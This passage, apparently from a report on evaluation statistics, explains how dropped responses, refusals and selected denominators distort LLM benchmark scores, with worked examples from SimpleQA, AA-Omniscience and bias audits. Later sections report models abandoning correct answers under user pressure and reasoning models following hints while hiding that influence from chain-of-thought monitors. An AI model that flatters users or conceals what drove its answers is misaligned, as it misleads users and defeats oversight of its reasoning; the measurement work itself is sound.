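Evaluators can also cause failures that look like the model's fault. The CyberMetric prompt ends with an instruction to answer in the format "ANSWER: X", where X stands for a letter. Foundation-Sec returned nothing on 490 of the 500 questions and scored 1.0%, and Gemma-4 copied the placeholder on 404 of them. No extractor could have extracted an answer from these responses, because they contained none. When Berriche and colleagues ran the questions on their common harness without the placeholder, Foundation-Sec scored 85.2% and Gemma-4 scored 95.2%.

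Their harness counts a model's empty and unreadable responses as wrong, but if the judge's service fails, it leaves the item out of both the numerator and the denominator. This makes sense because an outage at the judge doesn't reflect the tested model's performance, but grading the stored response again would be better because it keeps the item in the score.

### When dropping responses is safe

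As before, let u be the share of responses that are usable and e the error rate among them. Let h be the error rate the model would have had on the remaining items if it had given usable responses. Its error rate over all items would then have been

ue + (1 − u)h

An evaluator who drops the unusable responses reports e, which understates this rate by

(1 − u)(h − e)

The distortion is zero only if every response is usable or if h equals e. A comparison of two models is undistorted only if this holds for both models or if their distortions happen to cancel.

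Statisticians distinguish three types of missing data, which differ in what they imply about h. Data are missing completely at random if the chance of losing a response is unrelated to the item and to the answer the model would have given. In that case h equals e on average, and dropping the missing responses only shrinks the sample. Rate-limit errors on GPQA-Diamond can come close to this, since an overloaded server rejects hard and easy questions alike. But if the file lists the questions by subject and the limit takes effect halfway through, the later subjects lose the most responses, so the loss is no longer unrelated to the item.

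Responses are missing at random, given an item's recorded features, if the chance of losing a response depends on those features but not on anything else that affects the answer. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), a study of bias audits, provides a possible example. In one of its two datasets, Llama 3.1 refused 72% of prompts about North Koreans and 33% of prompts about Americans. The evaluator knows which nationality each prompt names. If refusals are otherwise random, the evaluator can remove the distortion by scoring each nationality separately and weighting the two scores by the original number of prompts in each group.

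The same correction works for error rates. Suppose half of the 1,000 questions in the invented example from the start are short and half are long. Model B's results might then split as follows.

| | Short questions | Long questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Usable responses from B | 450 | 250 | 700 |
| Wrong | 45 | 60 | 105 |
| Error rate over usable responses | 10.0% | 24.0% | 15.0% |

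Many more of B's answers to the long questions were lost, and its error rate on those questions was also higher. Weighting the two halves of the test equally raises B's overall error rate from 15.0% to 17.0%.

Data are missing not at random if the chance of losing a response depends on the missing answer itself, even among items with the same recorded features. Token limits probably cause this, because a model tends to produce its longest reasoning on the questions that are hardest for it. A host that cuts gpt-oss off too early on GPQA-Diamond therefore probably cuts off a disproportionate number of responses that would have been wrong. If so, h is greater than e, and dropping the cut-off responses overstates the model's accuracy.

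The usable responses can show that failures cluster in one subject or among long questions, but not that h equals e within such a group, because nobody has seen the missing answers. The best evidence comes from fixing the cause of the failure and running the items again.

### Reruns in the cybersecurity audit

Berriche and colleagues report that Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to the 1,000 questions in one CTI-Bench task, which asks models to match a description of a software vulnerability with the right category of weakness. Its other outputs included a single letter, a repeated number and blanks. Both readable answers were correct, so the benchmark's own code, which drops unreadable responses, gives Gemma-4 a score of 100.0%. Counting those responses as wrong gives 0.2%. Gemma-4 scored 70.9% on the common harness, so neither of the other two scores was a useful guide to what the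 model could do.

For six cases in the audit, the table shows the original scores under both denominators and the later result. The original scores in each row come from the same stored responses.

| Model and task | Usable responses only | All questions | Common harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4, CTI-Bench weakness matching | 100.0% | 0.2% | 70.9% |
| Gemma-4, SECURE weakness questions | 42.9% | 0.6% | 92.3% |
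| Primus-Nemotron, SECURE weakness questions | 100.0% | 9.4% | 94.1% |
| Foundation-Sec, SECURE weakness questions | 82.8% | 43.4% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.3, CTI-Bench multiple choice | 66.1% | 24.7% | 65.6% |
| Foundation-Sec, CTI-Bench multiple choice | 32.9% | 27.8% | 56.4% |

The audit lists 19 cases where the two denominators give accuracies more than 5 points apart. In all 19, the score over usable responses is closer to the score on the common harness. These cases include the reversal between Primus-Nemotron and Foundation-Sec described earlier, where Primus-Nemotron was ahead both when only usable responses counted and on the common harness.

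This gives limited support to dropping responses. Most of these failures came from prompts and formats that didn't suit the model, so they had little to do with how hard each question was. Refusals and token limits depend more on the question. The common harness also changed the prompts, the generation settings and the scorer. Some of Foundation-Sec's 23.5-point gain on multiple choice may come from responses where the original code extracted the wrong answer, rather than none.

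A score over usable responses is also unreliable when there are very few of them. Gemma-4's 42.9% on SECURE comes from about 14 responses. On a true-or-false task in the same benchmark, Primus-Nemotron gave few readable answers and none was right, so it scored 0.0% with either denominator. It scored 86.9% on the common harness.

Counting a response as wrong is less straightforward when items have no simple right or wrong. One AthenaBench task asks models to rate how severe a vulnerability is. The benchmark computes its score from D, the average distance between the model's severity ratings and the reference ratings:

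100 × max(0, 1 − D/7.7)

The released code ignores ratings it cannot parse, which affects nine of the ten models. Berriche and colleagues restored those items and assigned them the largest possible distance, 10. The affected models' scores fell by a median of 55.9 points, and Gemma-4's fell from 85.4% to 0.0%.

This rule is harsher than giving no credit for a missing rating. Suppose a model gives readable ratings for half of the items, and its average distance on them is 1.54, for a score of 80%. If each missing item earned nothing, the model would score 40%. Under this rule, each missing item counts as a distance of 10, which raises D to 5.77 and lowers the score to about 25%. Gemma-4 later scored 87.8% on this task on the common harness, so dropping its unreadable ratings had given a much closer estimate than counting each one as a distance of 10.

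### Refusals by judges

A language model that grades responses can refuse too. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) measured how often each of 25 models gave the same verdict on the same item under two differently worded instructions. In one task, the models had to decide which of two passages better answered a query about COVID-19 research. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined about a quarter of these requests, Claude Opus 4.7 declined 5.1%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined none.

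Sonnet's 1,000 calls on this task produced 583 verdicts, 249 refusals and 168 responses that the parser could not read. Sonnet therefore broke the format in 22.4% of the calls it didn't refuse. Counting refusals as format failures would raise the rate to 41.7% of all calls. The two problems need different fixes, because a better parser might recover an unreadable verdict but not a refusal.

Refusals are hard to count because providers label them differently. Anthropic's interface returns "refusal", services that follow OpenAI's format return "content_filter", and Google's returns "SAFETY" or "RECITATION". A script that checks for only one company's labels would report no refusals for the others.

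Bellibatlu and colleagues counted unreadable verdicts as disagreements and removed refusals, reasoning that a judge that refuses has given no verdict to compare. But a change of wording can determine whether the judge answers, and removing refusals then removes part of the effect the experiment was meant to measure. They therefore also calculated that Sonnet's consistency would have been 48.6% if every missing pair of verdicts had disagreed and 74.6% if every missing pair had agreed.

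In an ordinary benchmark, a judge's refusals would leave every model it grades with missing scores. If the judge refuses mostly on medical questions, the published scores will mostly reflect performance on the other questions.

### Refusals left out of bias scores

Bias audits often drop refusals before scoring, because a one-line refusal contains almost no text to measure for biased language. Kashif and colleagues examined what this removes. They gave three small open models prompts about people who differed in nationality and mental health, and collected two sets of 360 responses, one about feelings in social situations, such as renting someone a room, and one about practical decisions, such as housing assistance.

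All 154 confirmed refusals came from Llama 3.1. In the first set, it refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. In the second, it refused 58 about North Koreans and 33 about Americans. Dropping refusals from an audit hides this difference in treatment.

Putting the refusals back did not help. Kashif and colleagues scored the responses with seven instruments, including word lists and language-model judges. The table gives results for the first set from three instruments that distinguished between responses. A ratio above 1 means the instrument measured more bias in responses about North Koreans than about Americans.

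| Instrument | Refusals dropped | Refusals included |
|---|---|---|
| Bias-Lexicon (word list) | 2.16 | 1.95 |
| Llama 3.1 as judge | 2.38 | 2.03 |
| Mistral as judge | 4.96 | 3.78 |

Every ratio fell when refusals were included, so the group whose prompts Llama refused more often appeared to suffer less bias. Arithmetic explains most of this. Across the three models, 137 of 180 responses about North Koreans and 160 of 180 about Americans were not refusals. If an instrument scores every refusal as unbiased, including refusals multiplies the ratio by 137/160, a fall of about 14%. The falls in the table range from 10% to 24%.

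With HurtLex, another word list, the ratio did rise when refusals were included, but only because its software splits "can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" is on the list of hurtful words. The rise disappeared without that entry.

Counting a refusal as a zero lowers a model's score on an accuracy benchmark but improves its result in a bias audit, where zero means no measured bias. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate for each group alongside the bias score for completed answers. This is better than counting refusals as zeros, because neither number can replace the other.

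Detecting refusals is a form of answer extraction and carries the same risks. The audit searched for phrases such as "I can't", and 20 of Llama's refusals, all to prompts about North Koreans, used a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one. If the search had missed them, the ratio of refusal rates in the second set would have been 1.15 instead of 1.76.

The study shows that dropping refusals can hide unequal treatment, but not how common the problem is. Only one small model refused anything, and its refusals may have been a response to sanctions on North Korea rather than to nationality itself.

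### Four remedies applied to one example

In the invented example, Model A has 190 wrong answers among 950 usable responses, and Model B has 105 among 700. To compare the remedies, including imputation and the common item set, suppose also that A's lost responses were spread evenly over short and long questions, and that 680 questions have a usable response from both models. On those 680, A got 95 wrong and B got 102 wrong.

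| Treatment of unusable responses | Error rate of A | Error rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 20.0% | 15.0% |
| Count them as wrong | 24.0% | 40.5% |
| Impute them from questions of similar length | 20.0% | 17.0% |
| Worst-case bounds | 19.0% to 24.0% | 10.5% to 40.5% |
| Use only the 680 common questions | 14.0% | 15.0% |

Counting unusable responses as wrong is simple, keeps every question in the score and gives developers no reason to let a model skip hard questions. But it measures ability fairly only if the model caused the failures. If a host's rate limits caused B's 300 missing responses, its 40.5% score mostly reflects the host's limits.

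Imputation replaces each missing result with an estimate. Dropping missing responses is in effect the crudest form of imputation, because it assumes that the model would have done as well on the missing items as on the rest. Estimating from recorded features is better, but its accuracy is limited by how well those features predict the results.

Another model's results can help test whether the unanswered questions were harder. A answered 270 questions that B did not, and got 95 of them (35%) wrong. It got only 14% wrong among the questions both models answered. The questions B did not answer therefore seem to be harder than their length would suggest.

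The evaluator can also work backwards and ask how badly B would have to do on its missing questions to lose its lead. If A's error rate is 20%, B draws level when

0.70 × 0.15 + 0.30 × h = 0.20

which gives h ≈ 32%. A's error rate on most of those questions was 35%, so B could easily have ended up behind. This calculation is often more informative than a single imputed score, because readers can judge for themselves whether 32% is plausible.

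Worst-case bounds need no assumption about the missing answers. The lower bound is the error rate if every missing answer were right, and the upper bound is the error rate if every missing answer were wrong. The bounds are 190/1,000 and 240/1,000 for A, and 105/1,000 and 405/1,000 for B. The width of each range equals the share of missing answers.

The two ranges overlap heavily, so either model could have the lower error rate on these questions, depending on the missing answers. B's error rate could be anywhere from 13.5 points lower than A's to 21.5 points higher, before any allowance for sampling noise. With the same 15% error rate on its usable responses, B would need about 953 of them for its upper bound to fall below A's lower bound. The ranking would then hold whatever the missing answers had been.

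Bounds are therefore most useful when few responses are missing. They also include extreme possibilities, however unlikely. B would be very unlikely to get all 300 missing questions right when it got 15% of the others wrong. But the responses alone cannot rule this out, and the wide range shows that the 15.0% is unreliable.

On the common item set, A leads by one point. B appeared to lead when each model's failures were dropped separately because it was scored on easier questions. But with only 680 questions, a one-point gap is well within sampling noise. The comparison also leaves out 320 questions, which may include the ones B is weak on.

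### The common item set in LALA

In *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026), 41 of the 4,012 responses were blank. LALA consists of 236 open-ended questions about language and literature, written by experts. Human assessors scored the responses of 17 models from 0 to 2, and the benchmark reports averages as percentages of the maximum.

These blanks were only 1% of the responses, but they affected 39 of the 236 questions. Restricting the comparison to questions that every model answered therefore removed 17% of the questions, leaving 197. In a comparison of many models, a few scattered failures can remove a large part of a benchmark.

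One weak model, Ministral 3 14B Base, caused most of the loss of questions from the common item set. It had no training to follow instructions, left 22 questions blank and ranked near the bottom anyway. GPT-OSS 120B left seven blank, and Claude Fable 5 and Gemma 4 26B left six each. Without the Ministral model, the common item set would have contained between 217 and 219 questions. The other models' answers would have been the same, but they would have been scored on a different set of questions. Adding a model to a comparison can only shrink the common item set or leave it unchanged.

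The restriction had little effect on LALA's ranking. Foster and colleagues report the change for the 222 questions in their main comparison, of which 187 had a response from every model:

| Model | 222 questions, blanks count as zero | 187 common questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 72.3% | 73.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 64.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.9% | 59.9% |

No model's score changed by more than 1.3 points, and the top eight kept their places. Fable gained because the restriction removed its zeros for blank answers. Gemini lost a point despite having no blanks. Judging from the figures, it scored about 70% on the 35 removed questions, so the restriction removed some of its best answers because other models had failed to respond.

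The restricted comparison is fairer in one sense, since every model faces the same questions and none gets a zero for a blank. But it no longer measures performance on the benchmark the experts wrote. The blanks may also have been informative. Fable left one when asked to analyse the nonsense sentence "precutatording aferts can be retrous", and the records don't show whether a safety filter, a technical fault or the model itself caused it.

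Refusals make it less clear which questions belong in the common set. One LALA question asks for lewd anime recommendations based on a misread metaphor in a folk song. Three models refused without discussing the metaphor, while a Qwen3 model declined the request but explained the metaphor. An automatic search for refusal phrases might have removed Qwen3's answer along with the others. Dropping this question and one other that drew a refusal left 185 questions and did not change which three models led.

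Exclusions mattered more in LALA's second run, in which models answered up to 10 rewordings of each question and GPT-5.6 Sol graded the answers. Ministral 3 14B Reasoning failed on 757 of its 2,131 prompts. Its records contained numerical token codes but no readable text, which suggests a technical fault. When these failures counted as zero, it scored 19.3%, compared with 27.9% for Ministral 3 14B Instruct. Foster and colleagues then dropped the failed responses and the 23 questions on which every rewording had failed. On the remaining 199 questions, the Reasoning model scored 29.8% and the Instruct model 28.3%.

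That comparison uses the same questions for both models but not the same rewordings, because Instruct's score still includes rewordings on which Reasoning failed. In the original run, where Reasoning had no blanks, human assessors scored Instruct higher, at 34.9% to Reasoning's 29.7%. The runs used different assessors and different temperature settings for Reasoning, so they aren't directly comparable. Still, the small lead on 199 questions is weak evidence that Reasoning is the better model. Its score in the second run could be anywhere from 19.3%, if its failed responses would have earned no marks, to about 55%, if they would have earned full marks.

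## Error rates computed only on cases the model selects

Some metrics are conditional rates that include only the questions a model attempted, only the answers it initially got right, or only the answers that a hint changed. The model's behaviour determines the denominator, so two models can be given the same questions and return complete, readable responses to all of them, yet have rates that describe very different sets of cases.

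### Three error rates for models that may decline

Suppose models A and B each get 1,000 factual questions and may decline any of them. A attempts 900 and gets 90 wrong. B attempts 300 and gets 45 wrong.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 810 | 255 |
| Wrong | 90 | 45 |
| Declined | 100 | 700 |
| Wrong per attempt | 10.0% | 15.0% |
| Wrong per question | 9.0% | 4.5% |
| Wrong among questions not answered correctly | 47.4% | 6.0% |

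Wrong per attempt is the chance that an answer the user receives is wrong. Wrong per question is how often a user who asks all the questions gets false information. The last row shows how often a model, when it doesn't give the right answer, gives a wrong one instead of admitting that it doesn't know. A is better on the first rate and B on the other two. None of the three shows that A answered more than three times as many questions correctly.

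Whether A or B is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer is worth 1 point, a declined question 0 and a wrong answer −λ, A scores 810 − 90λ and B scores 255 − 45λ. B scores higher only if λ is above 12.3, meaning that a wrong answer does over 12 times as much harm as a right answer does good. That may be true for questions about drug doses but probably isn't for trivia.

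### SimpleQA and its successors

The best-known test of this kind is SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions described in OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024). A grading model marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The metrics include the share of all questions answered correctly, the share of attempted questions answered correctly, and the harmonic mean of the two, called the F-score. With c correct answers, m attempts and N questions, the F-score is 2c/(N + m). *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024) kept these metrics, as did *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a cleaned set of 1,000 of the original questions.

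Haas and colleagues tested 13 models without search tools. The table shows five of them, with the share of wrong answers calculated from the other columns.

| Model | Attempted | Right, of all questions | Right, of attempted | Wrong, of all questions | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.9% | 55.3% | 55.9% | 43.6% | 55.6 |
| GPT-5 | 94.6% | 50.9% | 53.8% | 43.7% | 52.3 |
| o3 | 99.3% | 51.6% | 52.0% | 47.7% | 51.9 |
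| Claude Opus 4 | 35.5% | 19.2% | 54.1% | 16.3% | 28.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 27.8% | 28.7% | 69.1% | 28.2 |

Claude Opus 4 ranks second in accuracy on attempted questions, ahead of GPT-5 and o3, although both answered more than twice as many questions correctly. Opus 4 was right on 54.1% of the about 355 questions it chose to answer, while o3 was right on 52.0% of nearly the whole benchmark. If Opus 4 mostly declined the questions it found hardest, its accuracy would have been lower had it answered every question.

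Opus 4 has a much lower F-score than o3 and almost the same F-score as Gemini 2.5 Flash. However, Flash answered 69.1% of the questions incorrectly, compared with 16.3% for Opus 4. The F-score doesn't reflect this difference, which matters to users who need to avoid false information.

The share of questions a model declines also depends on the prompt. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* reports that, given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the 1,000 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026, after comparing nine candidate instructions on 12 models, Epoch AI started adding one that begins "This is a guessing game, not a test" and asks for a single best guess. Across the models it re-evaluated, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%, and Epoch AI retired the old scores.

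Epoch AI reports only the share of all questions answered correctly. When models attempt nearly every question, this is almost the same as the share of attempted questions answered correctly. The new prompt makes the benchmark a better test of models' knowledge, but the benchmark no longer measures whether they decline to answer questions they would get wrong.

### AA-Omniscience

A benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, takes the opposite approach and tells models to answer only if they are confident. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its 6,000 questions on 42 topics. A grading model sorts responses into correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and not attempted (a). The main score is

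100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

which is the points system above with λ = 1, scaled to run from −100 to 100. The benchmark also reports accuracy over all questions and a hallucination rate, i/(p + i + a), which corresponds to the last row of the table for A and B.

The hallucination rate is easiest to interpret when two models have the same accuracy, because the denominators are then equal. Grok 4 and GPT-5 both answered 39% of the questions correctly, with hallucination rates of 64% and 81%, so GPT-5 gave more wrong answers. When accuracy differs, the rate can mislead. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of only 26%, but its accuracy was 16%, so it answered about 22% of all questions incorrectly. Leaving partially correct answers aside, about 58% of Haiku's answers were wrong, compared with 50% of Grok 4's.

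Readers often mistake the hallucination rate for a share of all answers. The DeepLearning.AI news article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* defines it as incorrect answers divided by total answers. But it also gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which add up to 142%, so the two figures cannot have the same denominator. The benchmark divides incorrect answers by the questions the model did not answer correctly. The model's incorrect answers are therefore 88% of the remaining 46%, or about 40% of all questions. Subtracting that from 54% gives a net score close to the published 13.

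Results from autumn 2026 still put different models first on different measures. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a version released in October 2026 without the questions that had become too easy, lists these leaders:

| Measure | Leading model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

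Fable 5.1 had a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrong, or roughly 69% of those it didn't answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate of 11% and its net score together imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% wrong. Carbon is therefore the better choice if a wrong answer does at least about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Argon was not among the top three on net score, so its accuracy is at most about 48%.

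A very low hallucination rate may only mean that a model rarely answers. In September 2026, before the revision, the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters. Such a small model is unlikely to know many specialist facts, so it probably declined almost every question. The net score has a milder form of this problem. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested. All of those models attempted at least 42% of the questions.

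### When each measure rewards a guess

Suppose a model is about to decline a question that it would answer correctly with probability q. The measure determines whether guessing would improve the model's expected result.

| Measure | A guess improves the result if |
|---|---|
| Share right, of all questions | q is above 0 |
| F-score | q is above half the current F-score |
| Net score | q is above 50% |
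| Share right, of attempted questions | q is above the current share |
| Hallucination rate | Never |

If a model attempts m of N questions and gets c right, its F-score is 2c/(N + m). One more attempt with probability q of being right changes the expected score to 2(c + q)/(N + m + 1), which is higher only if q is more than half the current F-score. A model with an F-score of 55.6% therefore gains on average by guessing whenever it has more than a 28% chance of being right. The F-score discourages wild guesses but still rewards many answers that are more likely to be wrong than right.

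A model's hallucination rate gets worse when it correctly answers a question it would otherwise have declined. If B answered another 100 questions and got all of them right, it would still have 45 wrong answers, but only 645 questions would remain without a right answer, so its rate would rise from 6.0% to 7.0%. The rate therefore shouldn't be a developer's only target.

### Pressure tests on initially correct answers

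Models sometimes abandon a correct answer when a user disagrees, a form of sycophancy. Researchers commonly test for this by asking a model questions, keeping the ones it answers correctly, disagreeing with those answers, and reporting the share it abandons. A more capable model answers more questions correctly, so its rate is computed on more questions, and the additional ones tend to be harder.

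Suppose a benchmark has 500 easy items and 500 hard ones, and two models each abandon 5% of their correct answers on the easy items and 30% on the hard ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy items right at first | 500 | 500 |
| Easy answers abandoned | 25 | 25 |
| Hard items right at first | 400 | 100 |
| Hard answers abandoned | 120 | 30 |
| Reported rate | 16.1% | 9.2% |

The two models are equally susceptible on each kind of item. A appears much more sycophantic than B only because hard items make up 44% of the denominator of A's rate and 17% of B's.

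Good evidence supports the assumption that models give way more often on difficult items. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed conversations in which a user objected to a model's answer, and compared each with an otherwise identical replay without the objection. Before applying pressure, they sampled each model's verdict 21 times on each of 240 short moral scenarios to measure how settled it was. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, the objection's effect was 39.7 percentage points larger on scenarios where the model's verdicts were divided than where all 21 agreed.

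For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect was 91.7 points on its ten most divided scenarios, 17.5 points where its verdicts all agreed, and 25.5 points overall. Huang and Zhang write the overall effect as a weighted total:

overall effect = Σ (n_b / N) × Δ_b

Here n_b is the number of items in uncertainty band b and Δ_b is the average effect in that band. A different mix of items would change the total even if the model behaved the same way within each band. The scenarios come with consensus labels, but Huang and Zhang did not treat these as correct answers, so the result is evidence about uncertainty rather than about correctness specifically.

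Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) provide a possible explanation in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*. They sampled three small open models hundreds of times on each multiple-choice question, with and without a hint that a professor, a friend or a dog favored one option. If p is the probability that the model picks an option, its log-odds are log(p/(1 − p)). On average, a hint from a given source raised the hinted option's log-odds by about the same amount for any starting p between 10% and 90%, although the effect varied considerably between questions.

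A constant shift in log-odds produces unequal changes in probability. A shift of 1 raises an option's probability from 10% to 23%, but from 40% to 64%. Two models whose log-odds shift equally in response to hints can therefore change their answers at different rates if one was less certain beforehand.

Selecting answers that were correct at first also distorts the results. If a model is right on half of its attempts at a question, a correct first answer may have been luck, and the model could change it when asked again without any pressure. Huang and Zhang found that models usually stick to an earlier answer more than this reasoning would predict. Even so, on longer arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed about 26% of its answers when the user did not object. A test without this no-objection control would count those changes as giving way to pressure.

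A rate based only on initially correct answers also leaves out useful corrections. On the arithmetic problems, an opposing opinion made Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandon wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than right ones, usually after redoing the calculation, while Haiku 4.5 abandoned right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones. SycEval, a 2025 test described in *PARROT* (2025), reported the two directions separately and found that most changes under pressure were from wrong to right.

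### Checking whether the selected cases explain a gap

Readers can sometimes use published counts to check whether different denominators could explain a result. *CausalT5k* (2026) tested models on 304 questions about cause and effect and reported how often they abandoned correct answers under pressure. The counts below were calculated from its percentages.

| Model | Right at first | Abandoned | Rate |
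|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 267 | 34 | 12.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 188 | 39 | 20.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 298 | 113 | 37.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 294 | 221 | 75.2% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 248 | 188 | 75.8% |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 shared at least 257 correct answers, because 267 + 294 − 304 = 257. Even if Sonnet abandoned all 37 of its other correct answers, it would still have abandoned 184 of the 257 shared ones (72%), while GPT-5.2 could have abandoned at most 34 (13%). The choice of cases therefore cannot explain the gap between them.

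The comparison between GPT-5.2 and GPT-3.5 is much less certain. There may be only 151 questions that both models answered correctly. On those, GPT-5.2's rate could be as high as 22.5% and GPT-3.5's as low as 1.3%. These are extreme possibilities, but we can't tell from the published totals which model is more resistant on the same questions.

### Whether written reasoning discloses a hint

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before answering, and developers hope to monitor it for signs of bad behaviour. Monitoring works only if the reasoning mentions what influenced the answer. A 2025 study from Anthropic tested whether it does by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports the study's main result as disclosure rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

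Young extended the test to 12 open models and 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each type of hint, and the hints always pointed to the same wrong option. For example, one hint cited a Stanford professor, and another claimed to come from a stolen answer key. The disclosure rate included only cases in which the model changed its answer to the hinted option. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the model's reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

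This rule gave every model a different sample. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) reports the number of cases for each model across the five types of hint written as text. The last column below combines those counts with the disclosure rates to give undisclosed changes as a share of all 2,490 hinted questions per model.

| Model | Cases | Disclosed | Changed without disclosure, of all hinted questions |
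|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 899 | 89.9% | 3.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 769 | 84.9% | 4.7% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 997 | 81.0% | 7.6% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 750 | 75.3% | 7.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,193 | 74.8% | 12.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 554 | 73.1% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1,308 | 68.3% | 16.7% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 900 | 62.8% | 13.4% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 732 | 60.9% | 11.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 580 | 56.9% | 10.0% |
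| QwQ-32B | 982 | 56.3% | 17.2% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 612 | 39.7% | 14.8% |

DeepSeek-R1 and MiniMax-M2.5 had similar disclosure rates, but R1 made about twice as many undisclosed changes because hints changed its answers more than twice as often. Qwen3.5-27B had a higher disclosure rate than OLMo-3-7B but made many more undisclosed changes.

The overall disclosure rate also depends on the mix of hints. Across all models, the rate was 79.4% for the stolen answer key but only 35.5% for a hint claiming that the model had chosen the option in an earlier conversation. The stolen-key hint contributed 3,232 cases and the earlier-conversation hint 650, so the overall rate of 69.7% mostly reflects hints that models tend to disclose. Giving the five hint types equal weight lowers it to 63.3%. The rate can vary even more within a single model. Qwen3.5-27B disclosed 96.4% of the changes caused by a hint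 about the automatic grader and 24.2% of those caused by the professor's opinion.

The hint may not have influenced the answer in some of the selected cases, because a model can switch to the hinted option by chance. If that happened on 3% of hinted questions, it would account for about 75 of MiniMax-M2.5's 554 cases, and the model would have had no influence to disclose in them. Repeating the questions without a hint would show how common such switches are.

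The numerator is also uncertain because it depends on how disclosure is judged. When Young had a combination of search patterns and other language models judge the same 10,276 cases, the overall disclosure rate was 82.6%, and Qwen3.5-27B moved from seventh place to first. DeepSeek-R1's rise from 39% in Anthropic's study to 74.8% in Young's is poor evidence that the model became more open, because Young's hints were more explicit and the judging criteria, and possibly the model version, were different.

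### When a conditional rate is appropriate

Some behaviours can only be measured on selected cases. A model can abandon a correct answer only if it first gave one, and its reasoning can disclose a hint's influence only if the hint had any. A rate computed over every question combines how often the model follows hints with how often it discloses their influence. For example, an undisclosed-change rate of 6% could come from a model that rarely follows hints and seldom discloses this, or from one that often follows them and usually discloses it. People who monitor written reasoning need to distinguish between these models, and they can do so using the rate computed only on answers the hint changed.

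Reports should therefore keep the conditional rate, but also give the share of items that met the condition and the number of cases. Readers can then multiply this share by the conditional rate to find how often the whole sequence happens. They can also use the count to spot rates based on very few cases. In *CausalT5k*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 100% of its initially wrong answers under pressure, but there were only about 10 of them.

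### Making conditional rates comparable

Evaluators can compare models on shared cases, such as questions both models attempted or answers both first got right. In the pressure example, if B's 600 correct answers are all among A's 900, each model abandons 9.2% of those 600. Using only shared cases can leave a small and unrepresentative sample, as with the common item set for missing responses. For example, hints changed 554 of MiniMax-M2.5's answers and 1,308 of Qwen3.5-27B's. If the two sets were unrelated, they would share only about 290 cases.

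Weighting to a common difficulty mix keeps more of the data. The evaluator calculates a rate r_k for each difficulty band k, chooses a weight w_k for each band, and applies the same weights to every model:

adjusted rate = Σ w_k × r_k

With equal weights for easy and hard items, both models in the pressure example have an adjusted rate of 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 30% = 17.5%. The weights matter when models differ within the bands. Suppose a third model, C, abandons 10% of correct answers on easy items and 20% on hard ones. With equal weights, C does better than A, with a rate of 15.0% compared with 17.5%. If easy items have a weight of 80%, A does better, with a rate of 10.0% compared with 12.0% for C. Evaluators should publish the rate for each band so that readers can apply their own weights.

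The adjustment leaves part of the distortion in place if the difficulty bands are broad. B's 100 correct answers on hard items are probably on the easier of those items, while A's 400 include harder ones. Evaluators can use other models' results to define narrower bands, though some may then contain too few cases to give a reliable rate.

Evaluators can instead group items by each model's own uncertainty, as Huang and Zhang do. This shows whether two models respond differently to pressure when they are equally unsure. But it leaves out how often each model is unsure, which matters to users because a model that is unsure more often will give way more often in practice.

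When models may decline questions, evaluators can compare their error rates at the same coverage, the share of questions answered. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) argues against treating low coverage as a failure without also reporting the error risk. An evaluator could ask A and B to answer every question and state their confidence, then score each model's 300 most confident answers. OpenAI found that models overstate their confidence but that higher stated confidence still goes with higher accuracy. Overstatement does little harm here because only the order of the answers matters. If A's additional 100 answers were all wrong but fell outside its top 300, they would not affect its score. A would then do worse than B's 15% only if more than half of its original 90 errors were in its top 300.

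## Different numbers of questions for different models

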